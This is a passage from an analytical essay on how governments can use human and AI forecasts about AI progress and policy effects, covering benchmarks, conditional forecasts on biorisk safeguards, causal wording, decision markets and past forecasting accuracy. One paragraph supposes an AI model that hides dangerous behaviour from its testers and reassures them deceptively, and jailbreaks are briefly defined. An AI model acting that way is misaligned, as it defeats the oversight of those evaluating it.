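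The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical model to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

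A more serious objection for governments is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question, as Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line*. By 11 August, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 had scored worse than the market price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying near a price that other people worked out, which it couldn't do on a ministry's private question about its own inspection team, because that question has no market price.

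Other evidence suggests that AI systems and the best human forecasters are close in accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews AIA Forecaster, a system with a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). But its developers ran that test after the events, and 1.65% of the search results may have given away the outcome. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best AI systems at about 31 points on another scale, behind the top professionals at 36. It predicted that the AI systems would catch up in about six months.

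The usual comparison between human and AI forecasters has also been somewhat unfair to AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that the comparison sets one model's forecast against the median of many people's forecasts, and a median usually beats most of the individual forecasts behind it. A ministry could average many AI forecasts too, but the gain depends on how different their errors are. If each forecast has error variance v and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n forecasts has error variance v × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n). Averaging a hundred runs of one model with an error correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by only 20%, while averaging ten people's forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by 63%. Adding models from different companies should therefore help more than adding runs of the same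 model.

### What AI forecasters offer a government

Even if AI systems were only as accurate as a human panel, they would let officials ask questions that the panel has no time for. Suppose a ministry is comparing 40 versions of a safety rule and wants to know how each would affect five outcomes by three different dates. If each member of a 20-person panel spent 15 minutes on each of these 600 conditional forecasts, the panel would need 3,000 person-hours. An AI system could produce a first set the same day and repeat the exercise whenever the draft rule changed. Staff could then send the ten most important forecasts to a human panel.

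An agency could also run a model on its own secure network and let it read classified reports. It would then not have to publish its questions, as INFER did, or rely on a private panel whose members lack clearance. However, Cassi's system depends on searching for fresh information, and a model cut off from the internet might do much worse than its public score, so the agency would have to test the version it uses.

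AI systems can also explain their forecasts at any length, but a fluent explanation may not be the real reason for the forecast. Officials can quickly run a partial check by asking for three probabilities: that a law passes, that a company obeys it if it passes, and that both happen. The first two should multiply to the third. If they don't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

### Asking AI about AI

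AI progress is hard for these systems to forecast because their training data is always out of date. A model whose data ended in April 2026 would have missed the jump in METR's task-length record in early May. Searching the web helps if the system looks up the latest figure instead of relying on the one in its training data.

Models also learn from what people have already written about AI, including the forecasts on Metaculus. If a model repeats the consensus in those sources, an official may mistake its answer for an independent opinion. The ministry could ask the model the question twice, once with access to existing forecasts and once without, and compare the answers.

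The companies that build the models also have a stake in many of the questions. A ministry might use a company's own model to forecast whether regulators will restrict that company's next release. Staff can test for bias by changing the company's name in the question and seeing whether the probability changes. They should also use models from at least two rival developers.

Some questions shouldn't be left to AI forecasters alone. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides dangerous behaviour from its testers, and asks the same model to estimate that risk. An honest model might give a reassuring answer 90% of the time, while a deceptive one would always do so. A reassuring answer should therefore raise the ministry's estimate slightly, from 10% to 11% (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90)). To learn anything useful about that risk, the ministry would need human forecasters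 and tests that don't rely on the model's own answers.

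## Estimating what a policy would change

The science minister still doesn't know whether inspectors would make AI research safer. To estimate their effect, she needs conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if a given condition holds. She could ask for the chance of a serious accident by 2030 if the ministry hires the inspectors, and the chance if it doesn't.

If the risk is 6% with or without inspectors, hiring them would waste money, however alarming 6% may be. A different safeguard that cuts a 2% risk to 1% could be well worth its cost. A minister can't learn from a forecast date for AGI which of her options would help.

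### The 2025 study of AI and biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) reports conditional forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and with safeguards in place. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

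| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

If these forecasts are right, then in a world where AI had given half of non-experts that ability, the safeguards would prevent an average of at least 850 deaths a year (0.85% × 100,000). A health ministry could compare that with the safeguards' cost.

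A government would have to check which policies the experts considered, though. The institute's list of key findings mentions two: protections against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The fuller description adds a third, that developers must keep the weights of their most advanced models private. A government can pass a screening law by itself, but it can't recall a model that a foreign company has already released. An official who read only the key findings could easily expect the 0.4% from a less demanding set of policies than the one the experts considered.

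The superforecasters' estimates were similar to the experts'. In the institute's 2022 tournament, by contrast, AI experts' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe was about six times the superforecasters'. A separate analysis, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that more capable AI could raise the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. In a survey, six experts and five superforecasters gave similar median answers, but the institute helped run that survey too, so it isn't fully independent support.

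The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent didn't expect AI to match the top virologists on the virology test until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities.

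The experts' estimate for 2028 should not necessarily be 1.5% now. Any one person could consistently give both 0.3% and 1.5% only if she thought AI had at most a one-in-five chance (0.3 ÷ 1.5) of reaching that level by early 2026, the date in the question. If she expected it in the 2030s, such an early result would mean that AI was improving much faster than she had thought. Her 1.5% may therefore include dangers from AI progress in general, which a virology score doesn't measure.

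### What a laboratory trial changed

A later survey suggests that officials shouldn't rely on the 1.5%. In mid-2025 Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI's abilities in biology, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use only the internet for a set of laboratory tasks, and the other could also use language models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast what share of each group would complete the three main tasks.

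| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The trial was small, and its percentages correspond to about five successes without language models and four with them, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested only models from 2025.

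Before they saw the results, the 77 forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. This matched the earlier panel's starting estimate, even though AI had already passed the virology test that the panel expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The new question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys also asked different people, and some of the 77 may not have heard about o3's score. Still, the conditional forecast was a poor guide to what a similar group believed once the condition had been met.

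Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although the summary reports that "most" lowered them. The range of answers also narrowed considerably from the first round, when the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. But the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so they may have converged without becoming more accurate, as can happen in a Delphi group.

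Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would believe if someone repeated the trial with newer models. If 25% of the people with language models succeeded, and 5% of those without, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The forecasters expected much lower success rates with language models, 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

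This kind of conditional forecast is more practical for a government because the government can pay for the trial. Officials could agree now to tighten the rules if a future trial finds 25%, without first settling how dangerous AI is today.

### Risk if a law passes, and risk because it passes

An official who asks for the risk "if the law passes" usually wants to know what the law would do. A conditional forecast can mislead them because governments tend to act when they are already worried, so a law's passage is also evidence of danger.

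Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will be very dangerous by 2030. A safety law would halve the chance of a disaster, from 10% to 5% if AI is very dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if it isn't. Parliament is 80% likely to pass the law if AI is very dangerous, but 10% likely otherwise. The table shows the average result across 1,000 possible futures.

| | Futures with the law | Disasters | Futures without the law | Disasters |
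|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 160 | 8 (5%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| AI is less dangerous | 80 | 0.4 (0.5%) | 720 | 7.2 (1%) |
| All futures | 240 | 8.4 (3.5%) | 760 | 11.2 (1.5%) |

A perfectly accurate panel would forecast a 3.5% risk if the law passes and 1.5% if it doesn't. The law actually halves the risk, but the minister could conclude from these forecasts that it more than doubles the risk. The forecast is higher with the law because AI is very dangerous in two thirds of the futures where the law passes (160 of 240), and in only about one in 19 of those where it doesn't (40 of 760).

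She needs to know what would happen if Parliament passed the law in every future, or in none. Passing it every time would leave 14 disasters (200 × 5% + 800 × 0.5%), a risk of 1.4%. Never passing it would leave 28, or 2.8%.

The same mistake can make a useless policy look good. If only careful governments pass the law, and careful governments also investigate accidents quickly, the risk will be lower wherever the law exists, even if the law does nothing.

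Either error could affect the biological study. If all the major economies screened DNA orders, governments might also be cooperating well on other dangers, or the world might have just had a near miss. Unless the experts ignored these possibilities, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% reflects them as well as the effect of screening.

### How to ask about cause

The ministry can avoid much of this by rewriting the question so that the danger doesn't affect whether the policy goes ahead. It could ask forecasters to assume that a lottery tomorrow will decide whether it hires the inspectors. The lottery's result doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, so any difference between the two forecasts has to come from the inspectors. Forecasters could also assume that the ministry will impose the policy on a fixed date, whatever happens before then.

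Governments can sometimes test a forecast of a policy's effect by applying the policy at random. A regulator responsible for 200 companies could inspect 100 of them, chosen at random, and score a panel's forecast against the difference between the two groups. This wouldn't work with the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI, because in such a small group chance differences would hide all but the largest effects.

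Holding background conditions fixed also helps. In the example above, the ministry could ask for the risk with and without the law, first assuming that AI is very dangerous and then assuming that it isn't. It would then weight the answers by the current probabilities of those two assumptions, 20% and 80%, which gives the correct risks of 1.4% with the law and 2.8% without it.

A forecasting question about a policy's effects should fix only what happens before the policy starts. For example, inspectors might reduce risk by persuading companies to delay dangerous releases. If forecasters must assume the same release dates with or without inspections, their estimates will leave out that benefit.

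The ministry should also ask for written reasons. A forecaster who writes "if they hired inspectors, there must have been a scare" has answered the wrong question, and staff can ask her to try again. They could also randomly assign half the panel the ordinary wording and the other half the lottery wording. A big gap between the groups' answers would suggest that answers to the ordinary wording reflected the circumstances of adoption as well as the policy's effects.

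Even when questions are well worded, forecasters may not be very good at estimating what a policy would change. Outside a randomised trial, nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice, so a panel can't build a track record on such questions as it can on elections.

### Forecasts for six economic policies

Karger and colleagues used some of these remedies in their study of AI's economic effects. They asked for growth and labour-force participation if the United States adopted none of six policies by the end of 2026, and then if it adopted exactly one. Participants had to ignore the political and other conditions that might lead to adoption. They answered again on the assumption of rapid AI progress. These are the economists' median estimates of each policy's effect in 2030, in percentage points, with the effect under rapid progress in brackets:

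| Policy | Annual growth | Participation | Chance of adoption by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | +0.1 (+0.2) | +0.5 (+1) | 10% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 10% |
| Universal basic income | 0 (0) | −2 (−2) | 0.4% |
| Federal AI programme costing 0.4% of GDP a year | +0.3 (+0.2) | 0 (0) | 15% |
| Tax on electricity for large AI users | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 6.6% |
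| Government job guarantee | 0 (0) | +1 (+2) | 0.8% |

The instruction to ignore the conditions of adoption was important because some participants wrote that a basic income would become inevitable if AI advanced rapidly. Without it, they might have pictured a country where many people had already lost their jobs to AI, and then counted those losses as an effect of the basic income.

The federal AI programme had the largest expected effect on growth, an extra 0.3 percentage points a year, which would make the economy about 1.5% larger after five years. Superforecasters expected only 0.1 to 0.2 points a year.

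Economists disagreed about the effect of better unemployment insurance, even though their median forecast was zero. Some thought it would keep people looking for work, while others thought it would discourage them from taking a job. A labour ministry would want to know about that disagreement before concluding that the policy was harmless. None of the six policies was a safety rule, so the study can't help a minister choose between safeguards.

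### Why markets handle these questions poorly

A prediction market can offer contracts that are refunded if a law doesn't pass. But their price will reflect the risk in cases where the law passes, rather than the law's effect on that risk. In the example above, a trader who valued the contract at the causal figure of 1.4% would lose money to one who valued it at 3.5%.

The problem is worse when the risk is small. A trader who thinks a 1-cent contract is worth only 0.3 cents would have to tie up 99 cents to bet against it, for an expected profit of 0.7 cents.

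Promising to follow the market would create another problem for the minister, because a well-informed trader with no stake in the decision can sometimes profit by getting the worse option chosen. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm for this result.

Suppose a minister will adopt whichever of two safeguards has the higher chance of working according to a prediction market. The market puts safeguard A's chance at 60%, which is correct, and safeguard B's at 40%. A trader knows that B's true chance is 55%. The market pays traders for reducing its squared error, as in the Brier score, and cancels all bets on the safeguard that the minister rejects. If the trader honestly moves B to 55%, the minister still picks A and the trader earns nothing. If she moves B to 61%, the minister picks B, the worse safeguard. The trader can then expect to profit, because her trade reduces the expected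 squared error by (0.40 − 0.55)² − (0.61 − 0.55)², or about 0.019.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a solution that adds chance to the decision. The minister could choose the market's favourite 95% of the time and the other safeguard 5% of the time. If the market multiplied payments on the less likely choice by 20, to make up for how seldom it paid them, traders would do best by being honest about both. The prices would also become causal estimates, because a lottery would make the final choice. But one time in 20, the minister would have to adopt the safeguard she thought was worse and defend that in Parliament.

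### Forecasts that nobody can score

Prediction polls don't need refunds, but they can score only the forecasts whose condition comes true. A careless answer that is 20 percentage points too high would normally add 0.04 (0.2²) to a forecaster's expected Brier score. If the policy has a 10% chance of passing, the expected penalty falls to 0.004. For a policy as unlikely as the basic income, it is close to zero.

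Karger and colleagues paid the experts by the hour and offered prizes for the best written explanations. This gives people some motive to think carefully about policies that will probably never pass, although the person who writes the most convincing explanation may not make the most accurate forecast.

Some researchers have proposed markets that settle without anyone checking the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that these markets reward honesty only if traders share a "common prior", meaning roughly that they would agree if they had the same information. Traders seem unlikely to share one on AI risk, since the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed after months of exchanging arguments.

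Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score even when the condition comes true. If 2028 passes without a major epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% will beat one of 1.5% by about 0.0002 on the Brier scale, and an official will learn almost nothing about whom to trust. A ministry can learn more by asking the same people to predict something that will be resolved sooner, such as the result of a laboratory trial. The 15 people who best predicted Active Site's results put the outbreak risk at 0.18% beforehand and 0.10% afterwards, both lower than the full group's medians. That is a reason to give the lower estimates a little more weight, though a single trial is limited evidence of forecasting skill.

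## How accurate the forecasts on AI have been

Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, but officials can check how the same panel did on questions that have already closed. They should ask for every closed AI question, the panel's forecasts, when it made them, and how a very simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change, would have done on the same questions.

She should also check whether the errors mostly fall in the same direction. If a panel has no bias, outcomes will land above its median about half the time. Ten in a row would land above it by luck in only about one in a thousand panels (1 ÷ 2¹⁰). That figure assumes the ten questions are independent, which ten coding tests may not be, because one new model could raise the scores on all of them.

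### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough check so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a review from September 2025. By then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including ones on AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the middle person in a ranked group of 100 and the person seven places higher.

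On AI, the two groups were not equal. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, the exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
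| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' for each outcome gives an idea of how much more an official should trust the experts. On the Olympiad, this ratio was 3.7. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent. But all four depended on advances in language models. If we treat them as a single event with a typical ratio of 2.8, an official who began with no preference should be about 74% confident that the experts were the better guides to AI benchmarks.

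Superforecasters made up for their lower accuracy on AI by doing better than the experts on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule that panels underestimate technological progress.

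Individual forecasters beat neither a simple rule that assumed no change nor one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the 38 questions favoured simple rules, because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The result covers all subjects together, so we can't tell whether the trend rule would have beaten the panel on AI alone.

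### The record on Metaculus

Between December 2018 and December 2019, Metaculus ran one of the first scored forecasting tournaments on AI with the AI Index, a project that tracks the field. Organisers interviewed people to find 100 questions that policymakers might care about, and participants made 2,700 predictions. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the average Brier score on the questions that had resolved was 0.146, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered 18% or 82% to every question would score about the same. The score is respectable, but many questions were still open, and those that resolve first are often easier.

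Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a better test of who forecasts AI well by collecting forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues recount that progress on tests such as MATH was at the far upper end of what experts and superforecasters had thought possible. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while superforecasters recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. In the second year, the machine-learning researchers improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

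The crowd's forecasts have been less accurate on mathematics. In early July 2025, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) displayed a related forecast that a public language model would reach Olympiad gold in January 2026. AI systems reached that standard later in July, though this didn't necessarily settle the question, which required a public model. An error of a few months is small compared with the error in the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast. The crowd's error was much larger on harder, research-level problems.

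### LEAP's forecasts so far

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but AI has already passed the thresholds in several. Murphy and colleagues reported that 23% of experts expected AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI had reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before that deadline, so the other 77% of experts had forecast too low.

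Todd is a member of the panel and scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted less, but AI passed 32% before the end of 2025. For the same date, he predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, which was also well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% a year early. He did better on METR's measure of task length, where he predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and most panellists predicted about three.

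The institute doesn't dispute the pattern. Its chief executive has written of being "underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters" on AI capabilities. The chief executive thinks documenting the error is useful, but identifying experts to trust would be much more useful.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve one or substantially assist in solving it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts.

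About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers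 the next day.

Other groups of forecasters had expected a solution later than LEAP did. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In mid-2026, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, based on only 17 forecasters. Another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), had 230 forecasters, and its forecast was 38% in late 2025. That was a much better forecast, though the question asked who would solve the next problem, not when. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis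 to be proved in 2035.

However, the forecasters may still score well. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, so no prize for either result can come before September 2028. Some LEAP panellists gave low probabilities for this reason. If the institute waits for the prize committee, the 2027 question will resolve "no" and a 10% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), compared with 0.81 if it accepts the proofs now. The Metaculus question with 17 forecasters also requires an AI that works independently and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, but a human mathematician worked on the Riemann proof.

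An official who wanted to know how soon AI would do important original mathematics would have been badly misled in either case. When she checks a panel's record, she should compare the forecasts with what happened in the world as well as with the official resolution. She should also read the forecasters' reasons. In this case, she would have learned from them that some of the low forecasts reflected expectations about a committee's timetable.

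### Adoption, money and harm

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have a more mixed record than forecasts of its capabilities. The best single source is a public survey that the website AI Digest ran in early 2025 and repeated for 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the first edition, which 421 people answered. Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

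| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
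| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but two of them only barely, and five flips of a fair coin would give at least four heads about 19% of the time. The errors were larger in the last two rows, where respondents expected about half the revenue that the companies achieved and about three times as much public concern as there was.

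Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. But there were only three questions, and each depended on OpenAI's judgment of its own models.

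Later forecasts of revenue were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it had reached $100 billion by July. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now. A finance ministry that used AI companies' sales to predict AI's effect on the whole economy would have overestimated that effect.

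Some forecasts of harm were too high. Forecasts were too high for the laboratory trial with novices but too low for the virology test, which suggests that forecasters underestimated what a model could answer and overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner do laboratory work. The evidence on novices comes from one small trial, so this pattern may not hold generally.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of nearly everything they cover. *AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and in July they revised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, projecting a rate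 of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

### Why the capability forecasts were too low

One likely cause is that forecasters relied on base rates from a period before AI could contribute. Many LEAP panellists who gave low probabilities on the Millennium problems noted that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. That is a 4% chance each year. From September 2025, this rate implies a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027 (1 − 0.96^2.3) and a 19% chance by the end of 2030. The experts' median forecasts were 10% and 20%, almost what this calculation gives with no adjustment for AI. The match may be a coincidence, since most panellists probably didn't do the calculation.

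The panellists who gave high probabilities had better evidence. They often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. The sceptics mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate publicity. A different company solved one first, but the timing was about right. Todd finds more generally that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that an outsider would have done well to expect that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

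Reliance on base rates can't fully explain the error, because it should have made people cautious about hydrogen too. AI Digest also gave its respondents an outdated starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's sales from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, so the old figure accounts for about 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, which few people expected.

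Forecasters can also underestimate progress on benchmarks. Researchers build these tests to be hard for current systems, so scores usually start near zero, and Todd admits he misread what small early gains meant. Suppose the odds of a correct answer double every three months, starting from a score of 2%. After one quarter the score is only 4%, and a forecaster who expects two more points each quarter will predict 10% after a year and 18% after two. The actual scores would be 25% and 84%.

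Forecasters also had to decide whether the acceleration in AI progress after 2024 would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is normally sensible, because unusual runs tend to end, but the faster trend continued. Panels that average their members' answers will tend to make the same compromise, even if no individual member does.

Part of the problem was that panels included few people who expected rapid change. The institute's chief executive was surprised by how few experts in AI companies and AI policy shared the expectations common among the companies' leaders. When such people did take part, the median forecast did not show their views. On the Millennium question, the top quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while the bottom quarter gave 10% or less.

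Nearly all respondents to AI Digest's survey expected rapid change, and they forecast benchmarks well. But those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so following the field closely may have mattered more than expecting rapid progress. Steinhardt's results fit this explanation, since researchers who followed the technology corrected their forecasts within a year.

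Outdated information is the easiest of these causes for an organiser to fix. The base-rate problem is harder, because superforecasters learn to start with comparable past cases, and that approach works on most other subjects.

### Why a fixed correction can fail

Adjusting a panel's next forecast by the amount its past forecasts were wrong can do little to improve accuracy. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecasts for the four benchmarks with percentage scores were off by an average of 10.1 points in either direction, and were 6.6 points too low on average. Adding 6.6 points to each forecast would have reduced the average error only to 9.8 points, even though that correction was calculated from the actual results. It would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld and made the other two worse.

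The damage could be greater if officials applied a correction for forecasts of AI capability to forecasts of harm. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that all happened. Raising that average to 50% would require multiplying the odds by about nine. The same correction would raise the 0.3% risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 to 2.7%, although the forecasters lowered their estimate after seeing the laboratory results.

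Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so an official who adjusts their forecasts for past errors may correct for the same errors twice. A correction based on the first year of Steinhardt's experiment would have pushed the machine-learning researchers' second-year forecasts too high, because the researchers had already adjusted. It would still have helped the superforecasters. Todd says his forecasts improved after the end of 2025, once he understood what had gone wrong.

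Statistical correction can work when there are many similar questions. Metaculus tested a method that adjusts its forecasting bots' probabilities up or down using a formula fitted to past results. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. This small gain came from two quarterly tournaments with a steady supply of settled questions, whereas a ministry's AI panel may have only a dozen settled questions, several of them about the same model.

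### What officials can do instead

The most useful change is to ask forecasters more often. In the first 18 days after LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened, METR's task-length record rose by 84% of the amount that the median expert expected by the end of the year. Those 18 days were 7% of the forecast period. A ministry could decide in advance to repeat a question whenever half of the expected change happens in less than half of the forecast period. Under that rule, the panel would have been asked again on 8 May.

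People may not change their minds when asked again. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, nine months after LEAP's first survey, 74% of those who answered again gave a rating of AI's impact within one point of their earlier one on a 10-point scale. That may be reasonable for a question about 2040, but organisers should at least show panellists their previous forecasts and what has happened since.

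Officials should also print a panel's past errors next to its new numbers. A briefing that gives LEAP's latest forecast for AI in mathematics could add a sentence such as "In September 2025 this panel's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and it did so a year later." A minister can understand that without knowing what a Brier score is. She can also see which way the panel has tended to err and decide how much that matters for the question at hand.

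A trend line is a useful comparison for a panel's forecast. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in AI systems' scores on ForecastBench and projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute later reported that they had matched them, within the margin of error, by July 2026. LEAP's panellists had given later dates, although they were forecasting the harder milestone of AI beating superforecasters. Trend lines fail when the pace changes, as happened with the AI Security Institute's eight-month doubling time. But if a panel forecasts much slower progress than the trend line, officials can ask its members what they expect to cause the slowdown.

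Choosing forecasters with a track record on AI questions should also help. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify LEAP's most accurate members and see what they believe about other subjects, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and markets. A government could fund these tournaments at the prices it already pays for small forecasting contracts.

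Selecting forecasters by their past accuracy on AI questions can be misleading, however. If AI progress exceeds nearly every forecast for two years, the people who always give the highest numbers will rank as the most accurate, whether they understand the technology or are just enthusiastic. An organiser can guard against this by including questions on which high forecasts were wrong. Someone who expected a large rise on Cybench, a smaller one on SWE-Bench Verified and little change in public concern has shown more skill than someone who gave high forecasts for all three.

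### Why a good record says little about 2040

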